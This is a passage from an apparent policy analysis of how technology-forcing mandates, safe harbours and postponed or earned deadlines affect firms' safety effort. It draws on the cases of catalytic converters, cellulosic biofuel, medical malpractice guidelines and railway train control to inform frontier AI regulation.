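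The ruling interpreted one clause, so Congress could allow an AI regulator to set optimistic targets. The diesel test might be a greater obstacle, because it applies "in the absence of theoretical objections to the technology". If Stanovsky and colleagues are right, advance assurance for current deep learning faces such an objection. A regulator that ordered developers to provide that assurance would have to explain why the objection was wrong or how a different kind of system could avoid it.

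### How waivers and fixed targets affect research

Even if the company under the duty could pay an inventor, it may have little reason to if the regulator will waive the target. *Investment in Cellulosic Biofuel Refineries* (Miao, Hennessy and Babcock, 2012) models this problem over two periods. Investors decide in the first period whether to build plants, and the paper compares their decisions under no mandate, a firm mandate and a mandate that the regulator can waive.

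If each plant's cost per extra gallon rises as it produces more, both firm and waivable mandates may encourage early investment, but the waivable one has a smaller effect. If that cost is constant, the waivable mandate does not increase early investment, though it raises the expected profits of the most efficient investors. Under some assumptions about future fuel prices, even a firm mandate makes no difference.

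A simple example suggests why a waiver could have this effect. Suppose three plants can make cellulosic fuel at running costs of $3, $4 and $5 a gallon. If the regulator cuts the mandate to exactly what they can produce together, the price only has to reach $5. The $3 plant then earns $2 a gallon over its running costs, but the $5 plant only covers its running costs and never recovers the cost of construction, so an investor who expected this would not build it. If the mandate stayed above what all three could supply, refiners would compete for the fuel and the price could rise above $5.

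The free waiver described earlier rewarded companies for failing together. In this model, a waiver also discourages outside suppliers, even without collusion. For instance, if a law suspended a safety duty whenever no approved audit existed, a new auditing firm could not count on customers while developing its method.

Clancy and Moschini study how the size of a possible invention affects the reward for seeking it. They compare a fixed mandate for clean fuel with a carbon tax equal to the damage that dirty fuel causes. In their model, one company can do research to make clean fuel cheaper, patent the result and charge producers a royalty. Before deciding whether to do the research, the company learns what it will cost and the largest saving per gallon it could produce, *m*. Every saving from zero to *m* is equally likely.

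Under the mandate, producers sell a fixed quantity *Q*, whatever the fuel costs. If the research saves *s* per gallon, the company can charge a royalty of *s* and earn *sQ*. The average saving is *m*/2, so the company can expect to earn *mQ*/2.

Under the tax, clean fuel sells only if it can compete with taxed dirty fuel, and its sales grow as it gets cheaper. In the model's units, producers sell a quantity of *s* minus the royalty. The company earns most with a royalty of *s*/2, which gives it *s*²/4. This averages *m*²/12 over all possible savings. The tax therefore gives a larger reward when *m* is more than six times *Q*.

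| Largest possible saving (*m*), with *Q* = 1 | Expected earnings under the mandate | Expected earnings under the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 |

If the research costs 1, the company does the modest project in the top row under the mandate but not under the tax. If the research costs 8, the company does the ambitious project in the bottom row under the tax but not under the mandate. The mandate is better at encouraging small improvements and the tax at encouraging large ones. Clancy and Moschini suggest that this helps explain why corn ethanol, a mature technology, met its targets while cellulosic ethanol did not.

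The model assumes a single inventor, linear demand and a mandate that the government enforces, which is not what cellulosic investors faced. Clancy and Moschini also concede that a tax may pay nothing for early steps that do not yet make the clean fuel competitive, even if later breakthroughs depend on them. They tried 16,807 combinations of assumptions and found that the tax always left society better off overall, but every combination used a version of the same model.

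An AI law with a fixed pass mark somewhat resembles the mandate. If the law allows one useful answer per thousand dangerous requests, a safeguard that cuts the rate to one in a million may be worth little more to a developer than one that just passes. A charge that keeps falling with the failure rate would reward the developer for the better safeguard. This is a reason to use a charge when the missing method requires a breakthrough, but only for harms that a regulator can measure well enough to price.

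### Why the outcomes differed

The carmakers started much closer to their goal. They had a promising device that several suppliers could make and other industries had used for years, while Congress was asking fuel producers to build an industry from nothing. The carmakers could also direct the work that their duty required. Their relief was only partial, because the interim limits still required most of them to fit converters, whereas EPA's waivers removed most of the original cellulosic duty.

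Competition also made it harder for carmakers to claim that the limits were impossible. In 1972 Engelhard announced that its converter had lasted the full 50,000 miles, although Ford disputed the test conditions. That December, EPA certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Volvo and Saab, whose American sales were suffering from rising costs, used cleaner engines to attract buyers. Dexter thinks that without foreign competitors, perhaps nobody would have shown that the three-way system was practical for mass production, and the government might have weakened the limits.

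EPA needed this outside evidence because it knew less than the companies it regulated. A consent decree had barred carmakers from sharing emissions research since 1969, which left what Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* calls an "information vacuum". EPA held hearings and made its own technical assessments between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to suspend the limits. The decree made collusion harder, but it probably also led companies to repeat each other's work.

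Because cars and cellulosic fuel differed in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. No one knows what carmakers would have done without the 1970 law, either. California was pushing for cleaner cars anyway, and General Motors reportedly planned in 1973 to put catalytic converters on some models even if Congress froze the limits, partly because the converters let the company tune engines to use less fuel. Lawyers and economists discuss these two cases because their results were striking, which makes the cases a poor guide to how often technology-forcing laws succeed.

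Both programmes also had a usable measure of success, which frontier AI lacks. Companies argued about details such as the driving cycle, but nobody expected the duty itself to produce the measure.

### Whether AI developers are more like carmakers or refiners

For safeguards, frontier developers look more like carmakers. They control the models, the computing power and the training records, and they already do much of the safety research. If the law required better filters against dangerous requests, or closer monitoring of agents, a developer could assign staff to the problem and test the results on its own systems. A duty might well increase that work, but it could still fail if the problem turns out to be more like producing cellulosic fuel than developing the catalytic converter.

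European standards are closer to the refiners' case, because developers can't finish a standard by themselves. A legislature that wants standards sooner would do better to fund the bodies that draft them and set those bodies deadlines.

Outside audits fall somewhere between the two. Developers can remove some obstacles by paying for audits, opening their records to auditors and giving them enough time with a model. If the main shortage is of trained people, steady demand should attract more of them, much as the court expected refiners' demand to attract more biodiesel. Illinois is relying on this response by requiring annual audits from 2028. But demand alone may not produce an audit that can rule out deception by the developer, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible.

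Commissioning an auditor also differs somewhat from Ford's commissioning of a catalyst maker. Ford wanted a converter that worked, because it had to pass EPA's test, whereas a developer may prefer an audit that finds no problems. Engelhard's officials claimed that Chrysler had dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for saying publicly that converters were feasible, though Chrysler said it had switched for economic reasons. An auditor that depends on a few large developers for work could worry about similar treatment, even if the law forbids fees tied to its findings.

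The same conflict arises if developers have to invent the test as well as the safeguard. In the 1960s California set up a public board that wrote the driving test used to measure emissions, and carmakers then had to build cars that passed it. If carmakers had written the test too, they would have had a strong reason to choose one their existing engines could pass.

A law could therefore make developers responsible for safeguards while the government funds much of the research on measurement. Some evidence suggests that such funding works. Clancy and Moschini cite an international study by Johnstone, Haščič and Popp of patents in five fields of renewable energy. Public research spending was the policy most often associated with more patents. Requirements to use renewable energy were clearly linked to patents mainly in wind power, which was already fairly mature. Governments may fund fields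 that are already promising, so the study can't prove that the money caused the inventions. A legislature could also charge developers a fee for the measurement research, so they would help pay for the missing test without choosing it.

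## Do safe harbours raise or lower developers' effort?

Supporters of safe harbours expect developers to take more care once the law specifies what counts as enough. Critics expect developers to do only what the safe harbour requires. Both can be right, depending on how much care a developer would have taken without the protection. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer has to guess how much care a court will demand, and it has little guidance while there is no agreed way to show that a model is safe.

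### How an uncertain standard affects care

Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, showed that a company in this position may take too little care, or may take too much by spending more on a precaution than it saves other people in harm.

A company may take too little care because it might escape liability even if it was careless, so it gains only part of the benefit of preventing harm. It may take too much because extra care also makes a court less likely to hold it liable at all. If the company escapes liability, someone else bears the whole loss, including the harm that the extra care did not prevent.

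Suppose a model causes $100 million of expected harm a year and its developer has a 50% chance of having to pay for it, so the developer's expected bill is $50 million. A new safeguard would cut the expected harm to $90 million, which makes it worth $10 million to society. If the safeguard also makes courts less likely to hold the developer liable, and the chance of liability falls to 40%, the expected bill falls to $36 million. The developer saves $14 million, and would pay $12 million for a safeguard that is worth only $10 million. But if the chance of liability falls only to 48%, the expected bill is $43.2 million. The developer then saves $6.8 million and would refuse to pay $8 million for the same safeguard.

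Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, give the general condition. Let *L* be the expected harm and *F* the chance of liability, and suppose that a little more care reduces them by Δ*L* and Δ*F*. Starting from the socially best level of care, the company will take too much if

Δ*F* × *L* > (1 − *F*) × Δ*L*

and too little if the left side is smaller. In the example, the left side is $10 million when the safeguard impresses courts and $2 million when it doesn't, while the right side is $5 million in both cases. (The condition is exact only for very small changes.)

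Courts' errors do not cancel out, even if courts are as likely to demand too little care as too much. In Calfee and Craswell's simplest case with balanced errors, the company takes too much care unless the best level of care removes almost all of the risk. This exception could matter for AI catastrophes. The best level of care against a mass-casualty attack would presumably leave very little risk, so the remaining expected harm would be small, and the developer would gain little by lowering its chance of having to pay for that harm.

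In *Legal Error*, a survey of this research, Schwartz (1998) concludes that companies will generally take too much care unless decision-makers' views vary greatly. Views about frontier models may well vary that much, since experts disagree about how much assurance the existing tests give. The theory therefore doesn't clearly predict whether developers now take too much care or too little.

The prediction also depends on what a careless company pays for. Craswell and Calfee assumed that it pays for all the harm, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. Schwartz describes an objection by Kahan and Grady, who think the company pays only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, the best fence for protecting passers-by from a cricket ground is ten feet high, but courts wrongly demand eleven. A ground with a ten-foot fence pays only for injuries from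 balls that fly between ten and eleven feet high. Because ten feet is the best height, an extra foot of fence would cost more than those injuries, so the ground keeps its ten-foot fence. If Kahan and Grady are right, uncertainty can make companies less careful but cannot make them take too much care.

Schwartz finds the objection persuasive in principle, but suspects that courts award damages for all the harm when they can't easily tell how much of it would have happened anyway. Courts will often have this difficulty in AI cases. If a criminal gets past a model's safeguards, a court may struggle to decide whether another month of testing would have revealed the trick. But the victim normally has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the loss, so a court with the same doubts could instead award nothing.

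### How a safe harbour changes the choice

A simpler invented example shows how a safe harbour can both raise and lower effort. Suppose each unit of care costs a developer $1 million. The standard a court will apply is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 8 units, and a developer that takes less care than the standard pays a fixed sum, *D*. Each extra unit of care between 2 and 8 therefore lowers the chance of paying *D* by one-sixth.

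The table gives the developer's total expected cost, in millions of dollars, which is the cost of care plus the expected payment.

| Units of care | Chance of paying | Total cost if *D* = 20 | Total cost if *D* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 100% | 22 | 7 |
| 4 | 67% | 17.3 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 33% | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 0% | 8 | 8 |

If *D* is 20, each unit of care between 2 and 8 saves $3.33 million in expected payments and costs $1 million. The developer therefore chooses 8 units, the most that any court could demand. If *D* is 5, each of those units saves $0.83 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer takes no care and pays the $5 million.

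Now suppose the legislature creates a safe harbour at 4 units, so that a developer taking at least that much care is not liable. The total cost at 4 units falls to $4 million whatever *D* is. This is less than the $8 million the first developer was spending and the $5 million the second expected to pay, so both choose 4. The safe harbour halves the effort of the developer that faced strong liability and raises the effort of the one that faced weak liability from zero to 4 units.

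These could be the same company dealing with different dangers. A developer might be very cautious about medical advice, because it leaves a written record, and do little about password theft, because victims may never connect it to AI. If an injury costs $20 million but victims can trace it to the model only a quarter of the time, the expected payment is $5 million. If they could trace it only a tenth of the time, the expected payment would be $2 million, and the developer would ignore a safe harbour that costs $4 million to reach.

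The legislature can't easily fix this by moving the threshold. With a safe harbour at 7 units, the developer facing strong liability would cut its effort only from 8 to 7. But the other developer would stay at zero, because it won't spend $7 million to avoid paying $5 million. It would meet the threshold only if it were below 5. To help both groups, the legislature would need to set different thresholds for different dangers or strengthen liability where it is weak.

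Developers facing strong liability may accept a demanding threshold. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large, well-advised companies will take less favourable rules if the rules are clear. When the law becomes less certain, a regulator is more likely to disapprove of what a company does, and the small adjustments the company can make to its effort recover only a small part of the resulting loss. In the example, the developer with *D* = 20 gains from a safe harbour at any level below 8, so a legislature negotiating with such a company need not offer it protection at 4.

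Less effort is sometimes better for the public. If the developer's last four units of care cost $4 million and prevent only $1 million of harm, a safe harbour at 4 avoids $3 million of waste. FIRE's worry about chatbots that refuse to answer useful questions is partly about this kind of waste. But if the same four units prevent $10 million of harm, the safe harbour saves the developer $4 million and costs the public $10 million.

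### Partial protection and all-or-nothing choices

The strength of the protection also matters. Suppose that reaching 4 units only halves the chance of paying, perhaps because a jury gives a certificate some weight but can still reject it. The developer with *D* = 20 would face a total cost of $10.7 million at 4 units, so it would stay at 8. The developer with *D* = 5 would face $5.7 million, so it would stay at zero. Partial protection changes neither developer's behaviour in this example. The final version of SB 813 makes an auditor's use of a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive in court, so it may do little by itself to raise or lower developers' effort.

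A safe harbour looks better when the developer faces a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to commission an audit. Schwartz describes a separate group of models in which a company either complies with a rule or breaks it. In these models, mistakes by courts always reduce compliance, because companies have less reason to comply if courts sometimes punish those that complied or excuse those that didn't.

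Suppose an audit costs $8 million and losing a lawsuit would cost the developer $20 million. Courts hold audited developers liable 30% of the time and unaudited ones 60%. The audit cuts the expected payment from $12 million to $6 million, saving less than it costs. A safe harbour for audited developers would cut their expected payment to zero. The audit would then save $12 million, and the developer would commission it.

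Many of the decisions that safety laws try to influence involve both whether to do something and how well to do it. A developer decides whether to let an outside team test a model before release. If it does, it must also decide how much access to give, how long the tests should last and how seriously to take the findings. A safe harbour that depends only on having an audit encourages the developer to arrange one, but not to make it a good one.

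### Care beyond the protected level

Once a developer qualifies for the safe harbour, further care does not reduce its expected liability. In the example with *D* = 20, a fifth unit of care then saves the developer nothing, whereas without the safe harbour it would save $3.33 million in expected payments. The developer might still take extra care to protect its reputation, or because its staff think it right.

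This loss is small if everyone already knows which precautions work, because the legislature can include them in the protected practice. It could be large for frontier AI, where the most valuable precautions may not have been invented yet. Suppose a model with 4 units of care still causes $6 million of expected harm, and a new monitoring method could halve that harm for $1 million. The method is worth its cost, but a protected developer would pay the $1 million and receive none of the $3 million benefit. It would have more reason to look for a cheaper way to reach 4 units. A safe harbour can therefore shift research away from improving safety and towards reducing compliance costs.

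Van der Merwe and colleagues make a similar argument about laws that protect AI companies if they follow certain standards. They expect such laws to give companies less reason to exceed those standards, and so to "ossify" safety practices while the understanding of AI safety is still young. They don't rule out conditional protection, but they oppose a broad, unconditional shield like Section 230, the American law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. They think Section 230 may have helped the internet grow quickly but hindered the governance of social media.

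A legislature could reduce the problem by raising the protected standard as methods improve. This would make developers adopt a new method once the standard includes it, but wouldn't necessarily give them a reason to invent one. As with ARI's rising federal minimum, a developer might choose not to disclose a costly safeguard. Outside researchers and companies that sell safety tools have the opposite incentive, since a higher standard brings them customers.

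Protection that ends when the model changes would also help. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A safe harbour tied to such an audit would keep pressure on the developer to check for new dangers, though only to the standard the audit requires.

A carefully designed safe harbour could also correct a serious flaw in ordinary liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may avoid investigating or recording risks, because a victim's lawyers could later use the records to prove negligence. Suppose a developer is considering a $2 million study of whether its model helps hackers. It already faces a 30% chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit, and internal documents describing the danger would raise this to 60%. The study would add $15 million to the expected payment unless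 the developer also fixed the problem. A developer that doubts it can fix the problem may therefore skip the study.

A legislature could require the investigation, or could tell courts to treat it as evidence of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest both, and also mention strict liability for some risks, under which a developer gains nothing by staying ignorant. Shielding the investigation from liability, but not the release, would probably raise effort at lower risk than a general shield. The developer could study the danger without legal risk, but would still have to pay damages if it ignored what it found.

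### What happened when doctors received protection

Some American states have tried safe harbours for doctors, who are easier to study than AI developers because medicine has thousands of written practice guidelines. But in *Medical Malpractice*, a 2016 report for a federal commission on Medicare, Mello and Kachalia found only limited evaluations of projects in Maine and Florida, and a simulation using past claims in Oregon.

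Maine let doctors who joined a state project use approved guidelines as a defence in malpractice suits. The 22 guidelines, in four specialties, covered about 3–4% of medical practice in the state. Evaluators used medical records and surveys to compare obstetric care during the project's first four years with care in the five years before it, and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire.

Doctors in the project improved significantly more than the comparison groups at following the guidelines on fetal distress. But the project had no detectable effect on rates of caesarean section, which fell among participating doctors but fell by at least as much elsewhere. Without the comparison groups, Maine could easily have credited the safe harbour with a decline that was happening anyway.

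Even the apparent improvement on fetal distress may partly reflect better record-keeping. The evaluators relied in part on medical records, and participating doctors were also more likely to document that they had followed the guidelines. The evaluators didn't examine whether the project made births safer.

One in five Maine doctors said the project had led them to change their practice, and many said they already followed the guidelines. 38% thought it had reduced the risk of malpractice suits. Five years after the project began, the state knew of only one claim in which a participating doctor had used a guideline as a defence. Some guidelines became obsolete, which critics gave as one reason for the project's limited success.

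Only 20% of eligible obstetricians joined Florida's project. By January 1998, its evaluators knew of no doctor who had used one of the guidelines in court, and they couldn't get data on how often patients sued. The project therefore shows that few people may join an optional safe harbour, but it provides almost no evidence about how protection affects care.

### Re-judging old malpractice claims

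*Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014) examined closed claims against Oregon doctors from 2002 to 2009 to see how they would have ended if a safe harbour had existed. Its abstract reports that a safe harbour would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in only 1% of 266 claims. Mello and Kachalia describe the sample as 907 claims and the share as less than 1%, but both sets of figures imply fewer than ten changed results.

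Mello and Kachalia give two reasons for this. Relevant guidelines existed for only about 15% of the medical situations in dispute, and doctors who had followed a relevant guideline had usually won without a safe harbour.

The study suggests more room for improvement in care. Where a guideline applied, doctors had followed it only half the time. According to Ubel (2014), a physician who summarised the results, following the guidelines would have prevented harm in 41 of 907 claims, or about 4.5%. For example, a doctor should have prescribed a preventive drug to a patient at high risk of blood clots.

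If a safe harbour had persuaded those doctors to follow the guidelines, it would have helped patients more than it helped doctors in court. But the study couldn't test whether it would have done so, because none of them had been offered one. Malpractice claims also come from cases where something may have gone wrong, so doctors in general probably follow guidelines more often than this sample suggests.

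The researchers also considered a law that would let patients use the guidelines against doctors. Ubel reports that doctors would probably have lost 14 more cases under such a law, more than they would have won through safe harbour protection. A law that lets both sides use the guidelines gives doctors a stronger reason to follow them, since they risk losing a case if they don't. That risk also makes the law less attractive to the people who usually lobby for safe harbours.

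Later work did not fill the main gap. *Defensive Medicine*, a 2019 review, reports that no safe-harbour laws were then in force to test the idea, and that nobody had measured how much protection guidelines gave in practice. It also cites surveys in which doctors said they did not trust guidelines to protect them legally.

American courts may soon provide a partial test of how safe harbours affect effort. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law influence courts, recently adopted new principles on medical malpractice. Under these, evidence that a doctor followed an authoritative guideline "may be" enough to find the care acceptable. This is weaker than a full safe harbour, because it permits a finding for the doctor without requiring one. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* defends the provision against two critics within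 the Institute, who object that earlier cases don't support it and that it treats patients' use of guidelines less favourably than doctors' use.

### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

Medicine had accepted practices before it had safe harbours. If a safe harbour leads more doctors to prescribe a drug that prevents blood clots, fewer patients will have clots. Until AI developers have an accepted method, their extra effort has no such assured benefit.

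The finding that safe harbours barely affect court results is also hard to apply to AI developers. Protection changed little in Oregon partly because courts already tended to side with doctors who had followed a guideline. Courts have no such tendency yet in cases about general-purpose models, so a safe harbour might change more results. But guidelines covered only about 15% of the disputed situations in Oregon, and recognised safety practices for frontier models probably cover even less. If so, a safe harbour limited to well-supported practices would rarely apply, and a broader one would have to protect practices of unknown value.

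Developers would probably respond more strongly than Maine's doctors did. A doctor may rarely think about a legal defence that covers a few procedures, whereas a frontier developer has lawyers who would study the law before each release. Some developers also have more room to improve, as the Future of Life Institute's index showed, and would be the most likely to raise their effort. The same legal advice would help more careful companies find out exactly how little they could do and still qualify for the safe harbour.

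Mello and Kachalia report a prediction that medical societies would weaken their guidelines if they knew courts would use them to protect doctors. Neither state project was large enough to test this prediction. Ball's critic had a similar worry about AI standards.

None of the AI laws and bills described so far has given developers a working safe harbour against lawsuits, so nobody could have measured how developers respond to protection under them. Arguments for and against such protection therefore rely on theory and comparisons with other fields.

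A future safe-harbour law would also be hard to evaluate with the method used for Maine's project. Evaluators could compare Maine's doctors with Vermont's because each group worked under its own state's rules. Frontier developers generally sell the same models in every state, so a safe harbour in California could also change the models that people use in Vermont. Researchers would have to compare the same companies before and after the safe harbour took effect, while the models, the tests and other legal rules were also changing. They would have a better chance of identifying its effect if the legislature first required developers to report what they spend on safety testing, how long outside testers get with each model, and what they do after a bad result.

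## Do phased and postponed deadlines raise or lower developers' effort?

Firms can get extra time to meet a safety duty in several ways. In a phase-in, the law staggers its dates from the start, as Illinois did by starting audits a year after its other duties. In a postponement, the legislature delays a date that firms were already preparing for, as the EU did in July 2026. An earned extension gives more time only to firms that have made some progress.

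When a legislature postpones a deadline, firms have reason to doubt the next one, because the legislature may move that too. A phase-in doesn't raise this doubt, because firms know its dates from the start. An extension that firms must earn also moves the deadline, but a firm that has done nothing can't get one.

### When waiting is cheaper

Suppose preparing for a new duty costs a firm $10 million now, and being unready when the duty takes effect would cost it $15 million in fines and lost sales. If the date is certain, the firm prepares. If the firm sees a 40% chance that the legislature will postpone the duty, the expected cost of being unready falls to $9 million, so it waits. It would also wait at any other chance above one in three.

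If every firm waits, postponement becomes more likely, because a legislature can hardly shut down or fine a whole industry, and trade associations can truthfully report that almost nobody is ready. If the firm raises its estimate of the chance of postponement to 60%, the expected cost of waiting drops to $6 million. Any firm that prepared has spent $10 million and may have gained no advantage over its competitors.

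But this example assumes that a postponement saves the firm the whole cost of preparing. If the legislature only moves the date, the firm may have to prepare later anyway. The table gives the firm's expected cost in millions of dollars.

| What the firm expects | If it prepares now | If it waits |
|---|---|---|
| The date will hold | 10 | 15 |
| 40% chance of postponement, and the duty never returns | 10 | 9 |
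| 40% chance of postponement, and preparing later costs 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 40% chance of postponement, and preparing later costs 2 | 10 | 9.8 |

A postponement therefore discourages preparation mainly when firms expect the duty to disappear or become much cheaper to meet. Expecting lower costs is reasonable when no accepted method exists, because a standards body may later require different tests. Waiting can then avoid wasted work, but only if someone else is developing the method, since if everyone waits, nobody will develop the cheaper method.

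Suppose instead that the firm earns an extension only by doing $6 million of the work by the original date. Doing nothing now would cost it $15 million for certain, so it does at least that much work. It then has at most $4 million of work left. Even if it still sees a 40% chance that the legislature will drop the duty, it can expect to lose $9 million by being unready on the later date, so it finishes the job. A phase-in can work the same way if its first date holds, because a firm that has completed the early stages saves less by stopping.

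### Train control on American railways

In the same law, Congress postponed the deadline for railways to install positive train control and let them earn an extension. The system slows or stops a train if the crew misses a red signal or drives too fast. It must also protect work zones and stop trains from running through switches left in the wrong position.

Accident investigators first recommended such technology in 1969, and several European countries had used simpler automatic controls since the 1930s, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015). But American railways often run trains on each other's tracks, so their systems had to work together. Each system also had more than 20 major components, and suppliers had to design many of them from scratch.

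Before the duty became law, the House of Representatives had passed a bill with a deadline at the end of 2014 and possible two-year extensions, while the Senate had chosen the end of 2018. Then, in September 2008, a commuter train driver who had been texting missed a red signal and hit a freight train in Los Angeles, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress settled on 31 December 2015 and gave the regulator no power to extend the deadline.

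Even so, most railways missed the deadline. GAO (2013), the audit office of Congress, reported that by August 2013 only one of four major freight railways expected to finish on time, and the others expected to need until 2017 or later. Two years later, 20 of the 29 railways interviewed for GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) expected to finish one to five years late. The regulator had received only three of the 38 safety plans it needed to approve.

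It is hard to tell how much of this delay was a choice. Some owners of radio frequencies refused to sell or lease them to the railways, few companies made the equipment, and one major component of the system that the largest railways had chosen was late. But GAO also found that some railways had put off train control to spend money on projects they considered more important, such as fixing bridges, according to The Regulatory Review. Those railways could have moved faster, though their choice may have been sensible, since a weak bridge is dangerous too.

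The threatened fines were modest. The regulator gave $25,000 as an example of the penalty for wilfully failing to finish a section of track, although it could also issue emergency orders. It had trouble identifying which railways were falling behind, because they often left their problems out of their annual reports.

In October 2015, about two months before the railways' deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018. This weakens Gerard and Lave's argument about carmakers, that firms take a deadline more seriously if the regulator can't move it, because the railways could still hope that Congress would.

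### Three free years and two conditional ones

The new law gave every railway three more years without conditions. A railway could then get up to two more, until the end of 2020, if it met six criteria. It had to:

- install all the hardware in its plan;
- acquire the radio frequencies it needed;
- finish training its employees;
- submit a new schedule that ended by December 2020;
- certify that it would comply by the date in that schedule;
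- begin advanced testing on trains in regular service or, for the largest freight railways and Amtrak, either do this or have the system working on more than half of the track that needed it.

Smaller freight railways and commuter railways could ask the regulator to accept a substitute for the last criterion.

Many railways were still far behind in 2018. A GAO report that March found that between seven and 19 commuter railways might not have left enough time to finish by December or to qualify for the extension, according to Progressive Railroading. The regulator estimated that field testing takes at least a year, but 14 commuter railways planned to start it less than a year before the deadline. *Positive Train Control* (Fleming, 2018), GAO's testimony to Congress, reported that about half of the 40 railways were still installing equipment in September and that 32 expected to need the extension.

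By the end of 2018, every railway had either finished or met the criteria for an extension. The Federal Railroad Administration's *FRA Publishes Railroads' 2018 Quarter 4 PTC Data* (2019) reports that all the necessary hardware was in place, although a year earlier 15 railways had been at risk of missing both the deadline and the extension. The table combines these figures with earlier ones from Insurance Journal (2018) and the final count from the Federal Railroad Administration (2020).

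| Date | Freight railways' track with working train control | Passenger railways' track with working train control |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 45% | 24% |
| End of 2018 | 83% | 30% |
| 29 December 2020 | 100% | 100% |

(The percentages cover only track that needed the system, and the two sources for 2018 may have counted it slightly differently.)

The passenger railways' figures suggest that firms do the work an extension requires and little else. In 2018 these railways bought the equipment and trained their staff, as the extension criteria required, but began using the system on little additional track. The criteria did not require different railways' systems to work together, and by the end of the year only 16% of about 233 pairs of railways that shared track had achieved this.

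The substitute criteria also allowed some railways to postpone the hardest work. Twelve planned to qualify for the extension through early steps such as field testing, instead of testing in regular service. Fleming warned that this would push the slower tests into 2019 and beyond. Easier substitutes made the extension more like an ordinary postponement, though the regulator had a good reason to allow them. A commuter railway that failed to qualify could have faced penalties while it still needed money to finish the work.

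The railways finished two days before the final deadline. This supports earned extensions, but it can't prove that the railways finished because of the conditions. The government also provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans, and suppliers had five more years to perfect their equipment. The 2015 deadline may have been unrealistic, since the Senate had chosen 2018 before the Los Angeles crash. Nobody knows how quickly the railways would have worked if Congress had refused to move the date, or had moved it straight to 2020 without conditions.

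### How markets reacted to a weaker target

When a legislature or regulator relaxes a deadline, it also affects the companies that planned to sell the means of meeting it. *Policy Shocks and Market-Based Regulations*, by Lade, Lin Lawell and Smith, studies three announcements about EPA's fuel targets in 2013. They provide some evidence for EPA's later warning that easy waivers discourage investment.

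That year the rising target for renewable fuel reached a practical limit. Most American petrol already contained 10% ethanol, and few drivers bought blends with more. To exceed that limit, refiners would have to sell more of those blends or use more biodiesel, and both were expensive. Credits for ordinary renewable fuel rose from about 7 cents a gallon before 2013 to about $1.45 by July that year.

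In August, EPA kept the 2013 target but said it would probably have to reduce the 2014 one. In October, Reuters published details of a leaked draft with large cuts, and in November EPA formally proposed them. Refiners can save some credits for the following year, so a lower target for 2014 made credits less valuable in 2013 as well.

Lade and colleagues estimated how much each credit price would normally have moved on those days, given the prices of oil, ethanol and soybean oil, and attributed any further movement to the announcements. Credits lost nearly half their value in the three days after the August rule, which reduced the value of the industry's 2013 obligation by about $7 billion. The estimates would be wrong if other important news about the credits had come out on the same days, but a fall this large is hard to explain in any other way.

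Among eleven publicly traded biofuel companies, makers of advanced biofuels lost the most, 5–6% of their value on the first trading day after the November proposal. Biodiesel makers lost about 3.5%, and companies that mainly made corn ethanol had no significant losses. Corn ethanol was an established product, and the law capped how much of it could count towards the later targets. The cuts therefore did the most harm to companies working on the fuels that the law would eventually require.

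The study did not measure whether these companies then invested less. It covered only eleven companies, so the results for each group depend on a few share prices. It also can't separate the effect of a lower target from the effect of less trust in future targets. Lade and colleagues argue that both would make investors more inclined to wait.

### Why investors wait for the next announcement

A company may delay an investment even when it expects to make a profit. Suppose an auditing firm could spend $10 million on a method for checking AI models. It would receive $18 million in revenue if the law requiring audits survives and $4 million if the legislature weakens it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Investing now gives an average profit of $1 million. If the firm can wait until the legislature decides, and invest only if the law survives, it has an even chance of making an $8 million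 profit and otherwise loses nothing. Its average profit is then $4 million, so it waits.

This assumes that the firm can't recover its $10 million and loses little by starting late. McCarty and Sesmero (2014), in *Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Investment in Second-Generation Biofuels*, applied the same reasoning to plants that turn corn stalks and leaves into fuel. Much of the equipment in such a plant has no other use, so it would sell for far less than its original price if the industry failed. McCarty and Sesmero found that investors would build a plant only if the fuel price were substantially above the break-even price. Being able to close the plant temporarily barely reduced this gap. Their model deals with uncertain petrol prices, not uncertain laws, but an investor who fears a change in the law has a similar reason to wait.

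AI developers can move researchers and computing power to other projects if a safety duty disappears, whereas an auditing firm may have built its whole business around one law. A postponement could therefore harm the supply of auditors more than it harms developers' own safety research.

Investors saw advanced biofuels as risky. Miller, Christensen and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring and Addressing Investment Risk in the Second-Generation Biofuels Industry*, estimated from share prices that investors would want an average return of about 15% a year from such companies, compared with 8% from large American companies in general. Uncertain policy was only one cause of the risk, along with volatile oil prices, the limit on ethanol in petrol and technology that often failed.

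The industry blamed EPA's delays for much more. The Biotechnology Industry Organization's *Estimating Chilled Investment for Advanced Biofuels Due to RFS Uncertainty* (May 2015) claimed that advanced biofuels had missed out on $13.7 billion of investment, mostly because of those delays. The organization is a trade association that represented companies wanting higher targets, so it had an interest in the result. Its paper also seems to compare actual investment with the $20.34 billion that companies would have needed to meet the 2015 target. Congress had set that target far too high, so many of the plants needed to meet it would probably not have been built under any regulator.

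The association's complaint about delays is more convincing than its total, because a company can't easily plan around a target issued after the year has begun, whether the target is high or low. EPA issued the 2013 targets nine months late, and by May 2015 the 2014 targets were more than 17 months late. Producers of cellulosic fuel had also waited an average of 29 months for EPA to approve their production methods.

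### Giving AI developers extra time

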